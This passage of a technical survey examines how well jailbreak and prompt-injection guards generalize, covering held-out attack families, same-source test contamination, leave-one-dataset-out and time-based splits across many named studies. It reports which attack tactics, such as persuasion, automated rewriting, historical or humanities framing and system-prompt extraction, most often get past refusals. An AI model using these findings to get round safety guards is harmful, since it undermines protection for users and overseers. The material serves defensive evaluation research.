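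Another 2024 study found that probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, transferred poorly to new attack methods. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Field and Casper compiled 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods and 300 harmful prompts, and trained probes to predict which attempts would succeed against Gemma 7B. On a random split, with every method in both the training and test sets, a linear probe was 93% accurate and a small neural network 87%. When the researchers held out one method at a time, mean accuracy fell to 64% and 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

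Only nine methods worked often enough to test, with 62 to 202 examples each. At least two of the nine relied on a persona, so some of the supposedly unseen methods closely resembled methods in training. Holding out whole families of similar methods might have given even lower scores. However, a guard only has to recognize that an attack's request is harmful, which is a different task from predicting whether the attack will succeed.

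Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond predicting success. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious input were more than 98% accurate on familiar data but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on other data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which concerns cyber misuse, concludes that both probes and language-model classifiers still have difficulty when the data changes.

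Transfer between tactics can be excellent when all the attacks have the same aim. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to extract a system's hidden instructions. When each of four attack families was held out in turn, the detector caught an average of 99.98% of the unseen attacks and raised no false alarms. Because the attacks shared an aim, the detector could learn to recognize it regardless of the tactic. The lack of false alarms is weaker evidence of generalization, since the harmless test prompts came from the same pool as the training ones.

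Training on a few more attack families may only slightly improve a defence against unseen ones. *Steering Beyond the Support* tested a defence that adjusts a model's activations, training it on one, two, three and then all six attack families. The average harm score on unseen families was 32.3% with one family in training, 29.2% with two and 29.6% with three. These averages aren't directly comparable, because each covers fewer families than the last. For the three families held out until the last stage, the average fell from 32.8% to 30.8% and then 29.6%. It dropped to about 7% once those three were in training too.

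### New versions of known attacks

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rapid Response* that no defence stops every attack, so developers should learn quickly from the ones that succeed. They gave their defences one successful example of each of six attack strategies, then used another model to generate 1,000 similar attempts per strategy. Their best defence was an input guard trained on these attempts and on harmless queries. It cut attack success by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks that used the same strategies, and more than 15 on an "out-of-distribution" set.

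The second set contained modified versions of the same six strategies. One strategy encoded text with a different code, and one that relied on many examples included more of them. An automated rewriting strategy added word-level disguises that another strategy in the training set already used. Under the criteria above, these are variants and new combinations.

Peng and colleagues say clearly that they tested unseen variants, but someone who reads only the summary could easily mistake the factor of 15 for a result on new kinds of attack. Even on these fairly similar attacks, about 6.4% of the original success rate remained, compared with 0.4% on the unmodified strategies. The harmful requests differed between the training and test sets, but all came from one benchmark, so the harms were probably familiar too.

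*DARWIN* (2026) goes further by excluding whole attack families from training. Its guard trains against an automated attacker that keeps generating new strategies. As the attacker's pool grew from 50 strategies to 200, the success rate of attacks from the excluded families fell from 54% to 26%. When the pool was fixed at 50, the rate was 49%. Broad and changing training data helped, although about a quarter of the unseen attacks still worked. Some of the 200 strategies may also have shared primitives with the excluded families.

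### From plain requests to disguised ones

Wang and colleagues' experiments test new tactics more cleanly because they started with base models, which had no refusal training. The researchers trained these models only on plain illegal requests and ordinary helpful examples. In the standard version, the models learned to refuse directly. In the Safety Reasoning with Guidelines version, GPT-4o first wrote step-by-step reasoning under written guidelines and checked its own output for safety. The researchers then filtered these examples and removed the guidelines before training, much as OpenAI did with its written specifications for GPT-5. OpenAI's deliberative alignment also trains models to reason about safety before they answer.

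The table gives harmful-response rates for models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

| Tactic | 8B, direct refusal | 8B, reasoning | 70B, direct refusal | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request (in training) | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Templates shared online | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| Cipher-themed prompts | 58% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Historical framing | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
| Persuasion | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |
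| Automated rewriting | 96% | 68% | 94% | 58% |

Reasoning helped with every unseen tactic, but unevenly. The average rate over the first four fell by about 45 points for the smaller model and 54 for the larger. (The paper's own averages are about a point higher.) The rates for persuasion and automated rewriting were still far too high for a released model.

After examining the successful rewriting attacks, Wang and colleagues added a guideline about invented roles and scenarios to the prompt. The rates fell from 68% to 14% and from 58% to 4%. The guideline is a useful repair, but because they designed it around the attacks that had succeeded, rewriting was no longer a held-out tactic.

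More training data did not reliably help the models that refused directly. When the researchers raised the number of plain illegal requests from 800 to 5,000, the smaller model's harmful-response rate fell from 7.5% to 3.5% on plain requests, but rose from 31.5% to 45.5% on templates shared online and from 84% to 92% on persuasion. They also used twelve times as many helpful examples, which may have made the model more willing to comply. A developer who tested only plain requests would have missed both increases.

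Wang and colleagues argue that the direct-refusal models already have the knowledge to resist these attacks but don't use it consistently. Taking the best of 64 sampled answers lowered the smaller model's rate on persuasion attacks from 92% to 32%. This supports their explanation but doesn't measure protection, because a user normally gets one answer and an attacker who sampled 64 would keep the most harmful.

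*AttentionSwitch* (2026) found much better transfer from plain requests. This defence selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. It rejected 96.44% of attacks on average when trained only on plain harmful requests, and 96.58% when trained on three attack families. Over-refusal was about 10% in both cases. So disguised training examples aren't always necessary, though an average can hide a weak result on one attack family.

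*Trust The Typical* (2026) describes a detector trained only on safe text. It flags anything unusual, so every attack tactic is new to it. At a setting that caught 95% of direct attacks from one benchmark, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of safe prompts, about a quarter of the rate for the best existing guard in the comparison. It performed worse on subtler attacks, which may look much like ordinary text.

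Models already in use show a similar gap between plain and disguised requests. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite harmful requests from an existing MLCommons benchmark in five styles drawn from literature, theology and other humanities, while keeping the harmful aim the same. Three AI judges voted on each answer to the benchmark's 7,047 items, and people decided the unclear cases.

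Across 31 models, the original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time. The rewritten ones succeeded about 55% of the time overall, and between 36.8% and 64.7% depending on the style. On Anthropic's models, the rewritten requests succeeded 16.7% of the time, 14 points above the originals. The gap for Moonshot AI's models was 72.5 points.

This is strong evidence that refusals depend heavily on presentation. It is weaker as a test of generalization to held-out tactics, because Galisai and colleagues don't know what the models were trained on and can only presume that the styles were new. The original requests may also have been unusually familiar to the models, which would widen the gap. The benchmark has thousands of items but covers only five tactics.

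### Do new tactics mostly recombine old ones?

If new attacks mostly reuse known techniques, developers could prepare for many of them by training on those techniques individually and in varied combinations. There is good evidence that attackers combine techniques. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) labelled the techniques in recorded attack conversations and found that most conversations used several. Role play appeared in combination with other techniques 331 times. *AI Security Leaderboard* also describes jailbreaks as usually combining several techniques.

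This doesn't establish that the parts of a new attack are old. Checking that would require a dated collection of attacks and a count of how many contain a primitive that no earlier attack used. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that the complexity of real users' attacks stays within a limit and does not grow over time. This fits with people reusing familiar parts, but the support is only indirect because a simple attack can still be new.

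Whether new tactics recombine old ones also depends on how broadly one defines a primitive. Role play, historical framing and theological debate are all versions of one old technique if "misleading context" counts as a single primitive, but if each counts separately, a new style is a new tactic. The claim that new tactics recombine old ones is plausible but largely untested, and broad enough definitions make it true almost automatically.

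If most future attacks will recombine known primitives, holding out an entire family is a harder test than most of those attacks will be, and it probably underestimates protection. A more realistic test would include every primitive in training but hold out some combinations. Ten primitives make 45 pairs, so a developer could train on the single primitives and 30 pairs, then test on the other 15. If many future attacks use new primitives instead, this test would make the model look safer than it is.

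Developers don't know which is closer to the truth, so they should run both tests and report the results separately. The test on whole families matters even if new primitives are rare. *JailbreaksOverTime* found that individual attacks can spread until they dominate the daily samples, so if one new tactic works, many users may soon adopt it for many different harmful requests.

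## When the test data share a source with the training data

Developers often use one generator to produce both the training and the test examples. The test requests then closely resemble the training requests, as they would in any random split. Both sets also share a list of harms and a labeller, so a model can get an excellent score on the test and still fail on requests from real people.

### How the circularity arises

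Suppose a developer builds a guard model entirely from synthetic data:

1. The developer lists the harms to cover, and nobody thinks of fake charity appeals.
2. A language model writes harmful and harmless requests for every harm on the list, copying the length and tone of a few seed examples.
3. A second model labels the requests. It wrongly marks hobbyists' questions about picking locks as harmful.
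4. The developer shuffles the labelled requests, trains the guard on 90% of them and tests it on the other 10%.

The guard scores well on the test because the requests are worded like those in training. The test has no fake charity appeals, so a guard that would allow all of them gets the same score as one that would block them. Blocking hobbyists' questions about locks even counts as correct.

The labeller's mistakes can also reverse the ranking of two guards. If the labeller mislabels 60 of 1,000 test requests, a guard that has learned to make the same mistakes scores 100%, while a guard that judges every request correctly scores 94%.

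The usual remedies only partly solve this problem. Human labellers can correct the answers, but the requests keep the same style and omit the same harms. New prompt templates reduce repetition, but the same model still writes the requests. Requests from outside bring in a new style, but if the developer discards those that don't fit the original harm list, the test still omits harms missing from that list, such as fake charity appeals. Anyone reading a test result therefore needs to know where the harm list, the requests and the labels came from.

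### WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix

Two datasets from 2024 show how widely a single source can be shared. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, an open synthetic dataset of 262,000 prompts with responses for safety training. To get realistic attacks, its developers started with two large collections of real chat logs and selected single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged. They kept only the prompts that drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model, about 16,850 in all.

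The developers read around 200 of these prompts and named 35 tactics. GPT-4 then searched the whole set and found about 105,000 uses of tactics, which fell into 5,700 clusters. Finally, language models combined these tactics with plain harmful requests to write new attacks.

This pool is unusually varied. By comparison, the developers found only 66 clusters in a sample of 500 queries from HH-RLHF, an older safety dataset. But the filters excluded attacks spread over several turns, as well as attacks that failed on the one model used for screening but might work on others. A test set drawn from WildJailbreak lacks these attacks too.

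Splitting the dataset also takes care, because its disguised attacks are rewrites of its plain requests. If a plain request is in the training set and its disguised version is in the test set, the model has already learned to refuse the underlying request. A researcher should keep each request and its rewrites on the same side of the split.

The developers did use an outside benchmark, HarmBench, to measure how well their attack method worked on existing chat models. Against GPT-4, the method eventually succeeded on 79.9% of the 159 harmful requests. This is good evidence that the attacks work, but it doesn't show whether training on them protects a model against attacks from other sources.

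Researchers still use WildJailbreak for both training and evaluation, and *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) describes it as a dataset for both. Either use is reasonable, but evaluating a model on WildJailbreak is a same-source test if the model was also trained on it.

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) used the same attack-writing method for WildGuardMix, a dataset for training and testing a guard model. About 87% of its 86,759 training items are synthetic, and the rest come from chat logs and older human-written datasets. The test set, WildGuardTest, started as 1,725 prompt-response pairs split off from the synthetic data.

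Three people then labelled each test pair, which makes WildGuardTest much better than a purely automatic test. But the requests still share a generator and a list of 13 harm categories with the training data. GPT-4 also influenced the labels in both sets. It labelled training responses to filter out bad ones, and Rao and colleagues rechecked only the test labels that differed from GPT-4's. Any correction would therefore have moved the test labels closer to GPT-4's, though probably not by much.

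They also tested the guard on ten existing public benchmarks, which are better evidence of generalization. However, a benchmark with a different name can still share a source with the training data. For example, Rao and colleagues drew 500 prompts from WildJailbreak's validation set to compare moderation tools, and the attacks in that set come from a method also used to generate WildGuard's training attacks.

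XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, is less obviously connected to the training data. Rao and colleagues modeled their guard's training prompts on XSTest's ten categories of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions. They then tested the guard on responses to XSTest, where it reached an F1 of 94.7% for detecting harmful responses. The wording of the test questions was new, but the developers had deliberately covered their categories in training.

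### Fence and SingGuard-NSFA

In *Fence* (July 2026), Lakara, Shi and Silavong built small guards for two applications at JPMorgan Chase. One blocks prompt injection in a search engine for financial reports, and the other blocks off-topic questions to a cash-management chatbot. The researchers had many harmless queries from real users but few harmful ones, so they had a language model write the harmful ones.

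To make the synthetic queries sound real, the researchers gave a second model pairs of queries, one real and one synthetic, and asked it to pick out the synthetic one and explain its choice. An optimizer then rewrote the generating model's instructions to remove the giveaways, and the cycle repeated.

In the resulting training data, every harmful query is synthetic and every harmless one is real, so a guard could do well by learning to detect machine-written text. The validation set has the same flaw, so a guard that used this shortcut would also score well there. The second model did take a similar shortcut when Lakara and colleagues let the optimizer revise its instructions too. It began detecting harmful text instead of synthetic text, because the two always coincided. The researchers then froze its instructions.

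The final tests avoid the flaw because they use only real queries, labelled by people. A guard that detects only machine-written text would label every query safe. The prompt-injection guard did far better, with a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe queries) of 0.92 on 467 safe and 114 unsafe queries. GPT-5.2 with a written prompt reached 0.73. This is strong evidence that the small guard learned something about real attacks.

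The off-topic guard's results are less convincing. Its macro F1 was 0.66, compared with 0.45 for GPT-5.2, but its accuracy was only 76%. The test has 154 safe and 46 unsafe queries, so a guard that passed everything would be 77% accurate. The off-topic guard's synthetic examples may have differed too much from real off-topic questions, or the topic may be hard to define.

Even these tests are only partly external, because their harmless queries come from the same applications as the harmless training queries. A low rate of false alarms may therefore not carry over to other users. Lakara and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only internal applications.

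*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from Ant Group's AI Security Lab, describes a guard for AI agents that covers 185 types of threat in 133 languages. The developers had 74 open models write paired risky and harmless examples. One Qwen model labelled the examples, a larger Qwen model checked the labels, and a translation model produced the versions in other languages.

Two of the developers' three benchmarks were built in the same four stages as the training data. As precautions, the developers wrote new prompt templates, removed test items that nearly duplicated training items, and required at least four of seven models to agree on each label. But the seven include both models that labelled the training data, and the guard is a fine-tuned Qwen model. The benchmarks also use exactly the same taxonomy as the training data.

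For the third benchmark, the developers adapted 562 examples from five public datasets on agent security. Their claim that it is fully independent of the training data by construction is too strong, because they kept only requests that matched a category in their own taxonomy. The same seven models also labelled the requests, and the same translation model expanded them into 3,435 test items.

The table shows what each test shares with the training data.

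| Test | Harm list | Requests | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | Same 13 categories | Same generator | People, with a check by GPT-4 |
| Fence test sets | Same application rules | Real users of the same applications | People |
| SingGuard-NSFA query and response benchmarks | Same taxonomy | Same pipeline, new templates | Seven models, including the two that labelled the training data |
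| SingGuard-NSFA cross-source benchmark | Public data filtered through the same taxonomy | Five public datasets, same translation model | Same seven models |

The largest SingGuard-NSFA model had an F1 of 96.95% on the query benchmark and 91.29% on the cross-source one. The published precision and recall imply a much larger change in the false positive rate, from about 4% of harmless queries on the first benchmark to about 33% on the second. F1 obscures this change partly because two-thirds of the cross-source items are harmful, compared with just under half of the query benchmark.

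The shared pipeline can't explain all of this increase. By the same calculation, Llama Guard 3, which had no connection to it, went from about 2% to 51%. The harmless cross-source items come from datasets of attacks, so many are probably borderline or mislabeled. SingGuard-NSFA's lead over its best competitor is more informative because both were tested on the same items. That lead shrank from 12.2 to 6.6 F1 points, which suggests that part of it came from testing on familiar data. SingGuard-NSFA's developers warn that their results on two benchmarks may be inflated because they built those benchmarks as well as the taxonomy and training data.

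But their query benchmark is an external test for other guards. WildGuard caught only 52% of the risky queries in it, a gap that WildGuardTest could not have revealed. Many of these queries concern threats to agents, such as misuse of tools, which WildGuard's developers did not set out to cover.

### Comparing synthetic with human data

Developers often want to know whether synthetic or human-written examples make better training data. They can't tell from a test set that comes from only one of those sources. A fairer comparison is a crossed design, in which the researcher trains one model on each source and tests both models on examples from each source.

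The two models should start from the same base model and be trained on the same number of examples, covering the same harms. Someone who labelled neither dataset should judge the answers. Suppose the harmful-response rates are as follows (the figures are invented).

| | Synthetic test | Human test |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on synthetic data | 4% | 22% |
| Trained on human data | 12% | 9% |

A researcher who used only the synthetic test would choose the synthetic data, since 4% is better than 12%. On the human test, the human data wins, 9% to 22%. To measure how much the models benefit from familiar test data, let *r(S,H)* be the rate for the model trained on synthetic data and tested on human data, and name the other rates in the same way. The same-source advantage is

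*[r(S,H) − r(S,S)] + [r(H,S) − r(H,H)]*.

The sum here is (22 − 4) + (12 − 9) = 18 + 3 = 21 points. The model trained on synthetic data accounts for 18 of those points, because it did much worse when the test data came from a different source.

This sum is more useful than either difference alone because it cancels out the difficulty of the tests. If the human requests were 5 points harder for both models, *r(S,H)* and *r(H,H)* would both rise by 5 and the total would stay at 21. A result near zero would mean that neither model gained from being tested on its own source. With 200 requests in each test, the margin of error on the 21 points is roughly 9 points either way.

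The advantage still doesn't show which training data is better. To find out, the researcher needs test requests from a third source that supplied neither training set, such as a different company's users. If the rates there were 15% for synthetic training and 14% for human training, the two would be about equally good, and the large differences in the table would mostly reflect familiarity with the test source. The third source also can't have influenced either training set indirectly, so chat logs that supplied tactics to the synthetic generator would not qualify.

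Each test also needs harmless requests, since a model trained on synthetic data might simply refuse anything that sounds informal.

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) ran half of this design in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*. They trained detectors for four kinds of bad output: toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy and answers that contradict a supplied document. In some training sets, they replaced the original bad examples with synthetic ones, made by prompting a model to misbehave or by steering it. Steering means adding a vector to the model's internal activations to push its output towards, say, toxicity. They then tested every detector on the original datasets' test splits.

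The detectors trained on original data had an advantage because the test data came from the same source. Deshpande and colleagues expected this and treated those detectors' performance as a ceiling. They had no synthetic test set to measure the advantage and no data from a third source to determine how much of the ceiling was due to familiarity with the source.

Prompting and steering can be compared more fairly, because neither supplied the test data. The best steered dataset beat the prompted one for three of the four kinds of output, but for each kind Deshpande and colleagues tried 28 steered datasets and only one prompted dataset. For contradicted documents, 19 of the 28 beat the prompted dataset, which is good evidence for steering. For hallucination, only 2 did, which could easily be luck.

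### Leave-one-dataset-out

With many sources, a researcher can use the same rotation as in leave-one-category-out, but hold out a whole dataset each time. If *D₁* to *Dₖ* are the datasets, the result for dataset *i* is

*LODOᵢ = Metric(f trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, tested on Dᵢ)*,

where *f* is the classifier and the metric could be accuracy. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied this method, which is common in other areas of machine learning, to classifiers that detect malicious prompts. The study covers 18 datasets with about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. They include harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract secrets, along with ordinary emails and questions.

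Fomin merged two of the datasets for this test because the attacker's task in both is to extract the same password from the same system prompt. If they had stayed separate, training the classifier on one could have made the other easy to classify.

The main classifier is a logistic regression on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the end of the user's message. It converts a weighted sum of these activations into a probability that the prompt is malicious. Its AUC was 0.996 under standard cross-validation, which shuffles all the samples into five parts and tests on each in turn, and 0.912 under leave-one-dataset-out, which tests on each dataset after training on the others. Given one malicious and one harmless prompt, the classifier ranked the harmless one as more likely to be malicious about 0.4% of the time in the first test and 8.8% in the second.

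The gap appeared in all four models that Fomin tested both ways.

| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

All four would have looked nearly perfect and about equally good under cross-validation. The leave-one-dataset-out scores may still be slightly too high, because Fomin used them to choose which layer of activations to read in three of the models.

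Official test splits, like cross-validation, overstated how well the classifier generalizes. Six of the datasets come with an official test split, and the Llama classifier's AUC on these splits was 0.997. When Fomin held out each of the six datasets entirely, accuracy fell by 1.2 to 25.4 points. The two accuracies for each dataset come from somewhat different samples, so the individual gaps are approximate.

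An average also hides large differences between datasets. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but the Llama classifier caught 90.8% of those in AdvBench and only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. On InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions hidden in the output of tools, the classifier using Llama's activations caught 98.9% of the attacks, while the one using the smaller Qwen model's activations caught none. Accuracy on WildJailbreak was 78.6%, but labeling every sample malicious would have scored higher, since about 91% of them are.

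Part of the drop in AUC may come from scores shifting between classifiers rather than a failure to tell attacks from harmless prompts within each dataset. Fomin combined the predictions on all the held-out datasets into one ranking, although each dataset's predictions came from a separately trained classifier. If one classifier gives higher scores to everything, its harmless prompts can rank above another's attacks. The best threshold did vary widely, from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another. Such shifts would still cause errors in a deployed guard with a fixed threshold.

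### Learning the dataset instead of the attack

Eleven of the 17 datasets in the merged collection are entirely malicious or entirely harmless. If a classifier can tell that a prompt comes from a collection of company emails, it can label the prompt harmless without looking for an attack. To see whether this was possible, Fomin trained another classifier to identify each sample's dataset. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the 18.

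This shows that the shortcut was available, but not how much the attack classifier used it. Datasets with only one label can't fully explain the accuracy gap, because it remained when Fomin looked only at datasets with both labels. Without one dataset that was 95% malicious, the other five had an average gap of 12.5 points.

Fomin then looked for the shortcuts themselves with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. A classifier trained on these features gives each feature *j* a coefficient *wⱼ*. Fomin retrained it without each dataset in turn and computed the feature's retention:

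*rⱼ = the smallest value of wⱼ(without Dᵢ) / wⱼ over all datasets Dᵢ*.

Suppose a feature's coefficient is 2.0 with all three datasets, and 1.9, 1.7 and 0.1 when the first, second and third are left out in turn. Its retention is 0.1/2.0 = 0.05, so nearly all its apparent value came from the third dataset. A feature with a retention close to 1 is useful whichever dataset is missing.

Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5, which made shortcuts of 14 of the 50 most important features for Llama and 22 of 50 for Gemma. The cutoff is arbitrary, and Llama's share would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts would have passed a simpler check because they were much more active on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, even though their usefulness depended on a particular dataset.

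Removing Llama's shortcuts only lowered its average AUC on the mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Retention is useful for finding suspicious features, but deleting those features doesn't fix the classifier.

### Seven remedies that failed

Fomin tried seven ways to make the classifier generalize better to unseen datasets, six on Llama and one on Gemma. The table shows how each one changed the overall leave-one-dataset-out result.

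| Remedy | How it works | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | Trains the classifier to hide which dataset a sample came from | +0.4 |
| Subspace projection | Removes the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting by inverse size | Gives samples from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| Weighting by inverse square root of size | Does the same more gently | −0.5 |
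| Category reweighting | Balances the types of attack | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | Balances malicious and harmless samples | 0.0 or −0.1, depending on the version |
| Removing shortcut features (Gemma) | Sets the 22 shortcuts to zero | +0.7 |

None of the methods came close to closing the gap. Fomin tuned them reasonably but not exhaustively, so better settings may exist. Domain-adversarial training was unstable, and it improved results on some datasets but worsened them on others.

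The most informative failure was subspace projection, which removes the directions that identify datasets. It raised accuracy on one dataset of email attacks by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions instead made almost no difference, so the directions that identify datasets seem to overlap with those that identify attacks. A dataset of hidden instructions in emails differs from others partly in the kind of attack it contains, so removing what identifies the dataset also removes some of the information a guard needs to detect attacks.

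### Holding out related datasets together

Leave-one-dataset-out can still be too easy a test if the training data still include a similar dataset. To check this, Fomin also ran leave-one-category-out, where the categories are broad types of prompt rather than harms such as fraud. The table gives the Llama classifier's accuracy.

| Type of prompt held out | One dataset at a time | Whole category |
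|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect prompt injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The drop for harmful requests was big because the category contains only AdvBench and HarmBench, which look very similar in Llama's activations. When only AdvBench was held out, the classifier could still learn from HarmBench, and vice versa. When both were held out, it missed more than half of the harmful requests.

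Accuracy on one dataset of email attacks rose by 9.9 points when Fomin also held out the other two injection datasets from training, perhaps because the classifier had learned misleading patterns from them.

Fomin notes that leave-one-dataset-out testing understates the problem when the datasets share methods. Researchers can reduce this risk by tracing how each dataset was made and holding out related datasets together. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, for instance, belong in the same group. A developer with only one synthetic dataset could instead hold out the examples written by some of the models that generated it. SingGuard-NSFA's developers used 74 models to write their examples, so they could leave out one model family at a time, although the training and test data would still share the same taxonomy and labels.

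Datasets that appear independent can also share samples. Fomin found that 10.5% of the samples were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation doesn't eliminate this leakage, although Fomin suggests it does, because when two datasets contain the same prompt, holding out one leaves the other copy in training. The results on harmless prompts are therefore probably a little too good.

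### What leave-one-dataset-out leaves untested

If real traffic differs from all the chosen datasets, the score may be too high or too low, and the researcher can't tell which from the test alone. Fomin recommends choosing datasets that differ in their attacks and formatting.

The method also requires one training run per dataset. Fomin's logistic regressions took minutes each, but for a large chat model the compute required would be as serious a problem as in a full rotation over harm categories. The results concern only detectors and don't show whether the underlying model would have answered the malicious prompts.

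Finally, no attacker adapts during the test. Fomin warns that a classifier that performs similarly under cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out evaluation may still be easy to defeat with attacks designed to evade it.

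## Training on earlier data and testing on later data

A temporal holdout shows how well a safeguard works as attacks and requests change. A leave-one-dataset-out test can't show this if all its datasets come from the same years. In a temporal holdout, the researcher picks a cutoff date, trains only on examples from before it, and tests on each later month or quarter in turn. This resembles deployment, where a developer trains a guard model on past attacks and then runs it against whatever people try next. Testing each period separately also shows how quickly protection declines.

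### The precedent in malware detection

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) retested detectors of malicious Android apps when published F1 scores were as high as 0.99. They collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. The table shows F1 for two well-known detectors under different training and test splits of these apps.

| Split | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
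|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation over all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Train on later apps, test on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Malware comes in families of close variants. Cross-validation usually puts at least one member of every family in the training set, but a deployed detector also has to classify apps from families that did not exist during its training. The third split is also misleading because, if the harmless apps are newer than the malicious ones, a detector can separate them by the Android features they use, without learning anything about malware.

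Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules for a fair test:

1. Every training example must be older than every test example.
2. Within each test period, the harmful and harmless examples must come from the same dates.
3. The share of harmful examples in the test must match their share in real use.

Breaking the third rule, which isn't about time, can inflate F1 a great deal. MaMaDroid's published F1 of 0.99 came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malicious.

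To summarise performance over several periods, they use the area under time (AUT). If *f(xₖ)* is the score in period *k*, and there are *N* periods, then

*AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(xₖ) + f(xₖ₊₁)] / 2*,

where the sum runs from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1. Suppose a guard's F1 is 0.95, 0.85, 0.65 and 0.35 in four successive months. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.90, 0.75 and 0.50, so the AUT is 2.15/3 = 0.72. A guard that scored 0.72 every month would have the same AUT, although by the fourth month it would be far better. The formula also gives the last period only half the weight of a middle one, and the last period is often the one a developer cares about most. Researchers should therefore publish the monthly scores alongside the AUT.

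Splitting by time also changed how two detectors compared. DREBIN and a deep-learning detector scored about the same under cross-validation. Over the 24 later months, the deep-learning detector had an AUT of 0.64 and DREBIN had 0.58, though DREBIN was ahead for the first few months.

Decay is sometimes milder. *AsmRAG* (2026) tested malware detectors on samples that first appeared between June 2023 and December 2024. The F1 of EMBER, an established detector, fell only from 0.948 on the earliest quarter of the samples to 0.905 on the latest.

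### Choices that make a time split fair or unfair

Researchers can date an attack by when someone invented it, when someone published it, or when people began to use it, though the date of invention is usually unknown. Suppose someone posts a jailbreak in March, it becomes popular in June, and the cutoff is 1 May. The jailbreak belongs in the training set if researchers go by publication date, but in the test set if they go by date of use. Publication dates suit a developer who follows the forums where people share attacks. If a developer learns of attacks only from its own traffic, dates of use are a better fit.

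Attackers also keep using old attacks after the cutoff, so a realistic test should include them, but they can hide a guard's failures on new attacks. If a guard catches all 800 old attacks in a month but misses 50 of the 200 new ones, its miss rate is 5% overall but 25% on new attacks. Researchers should report both figures.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) trained three network intrusion detectors on the earliest 70% of each attack family's traffic and tested them on the rest. They caught between 96.2% and 99.8% of the later traffic. When the study held out whole attack families instead, the same types of detector caught an average of only 18% to 70%. The later traffic was hardly new, because it came from the same recorded attacks as the training traffic.

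Labels can arrive long after the examples do. Antivirus programs sometimes change their verdict on an app, and these verdicts take about a year to settle, so Pendlebury and colleagues included no apps from after 2016. The training set should contain only labels that were available at the cutoff, while the test should use the best labels available now. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) keeps programs in the training data even if they were later labeled malicious, because deleting them would use knowledge from the test period. The researchers also choose the model version and alarm threshold without using data from the test period.

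Harmless traffic also changes over time. The intrusion researchers set their thresholds to give a false positive rate of 1% on earlier traffic, but the rate rose to between 1.4% and 1.6% on later traffic. A guard's developer could see a similar increase when users take up a new product or start discussing a new event.

A guard trained only on examples from before the cutoff may still be built on a language model with newer pretraining text, which may include the "future" attacks. The safest cutoff is later than both the safety data and the base model's training data. Even that may not be enough, since a model provider can get private access to material before its public date, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out. Later models can also train on a test once researchers publish it, so a time split that is clean for one model may be contaminated for the next.

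### Ten months of jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* applies a temporal holdout to jailbreak detection. Its dataset contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. The harmless queries come from dated chat logs covering the same months, as the second TESSERACT rule requires.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated uses of 76 prompts from JailbreakChat, a website where people shared jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers recovered the vote counts from 188 archived copies of the site and drew ten jailbreaks for each day. Half the time, on average, they chose in proportion to total votes, to imitate novices who pick well-known prompts. Otherwise they chose in proportion to how fast a prompt was gaining votes, to imitate experienced users who follow trends. A prompt entered the simulation on the day it gained the most votes. The other 900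 or so jailbreaks came from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers checked them by hand.

This is a reasonable model of how attacks spread, but votes aren't records of use. The 3,000 samples are also much less varied than 3,000 different prompts would be, because each prompt appears about 40 times on average. A prompt that was popular in the first month could keep appearing for the rest of the year, which would make the later months an easier test.

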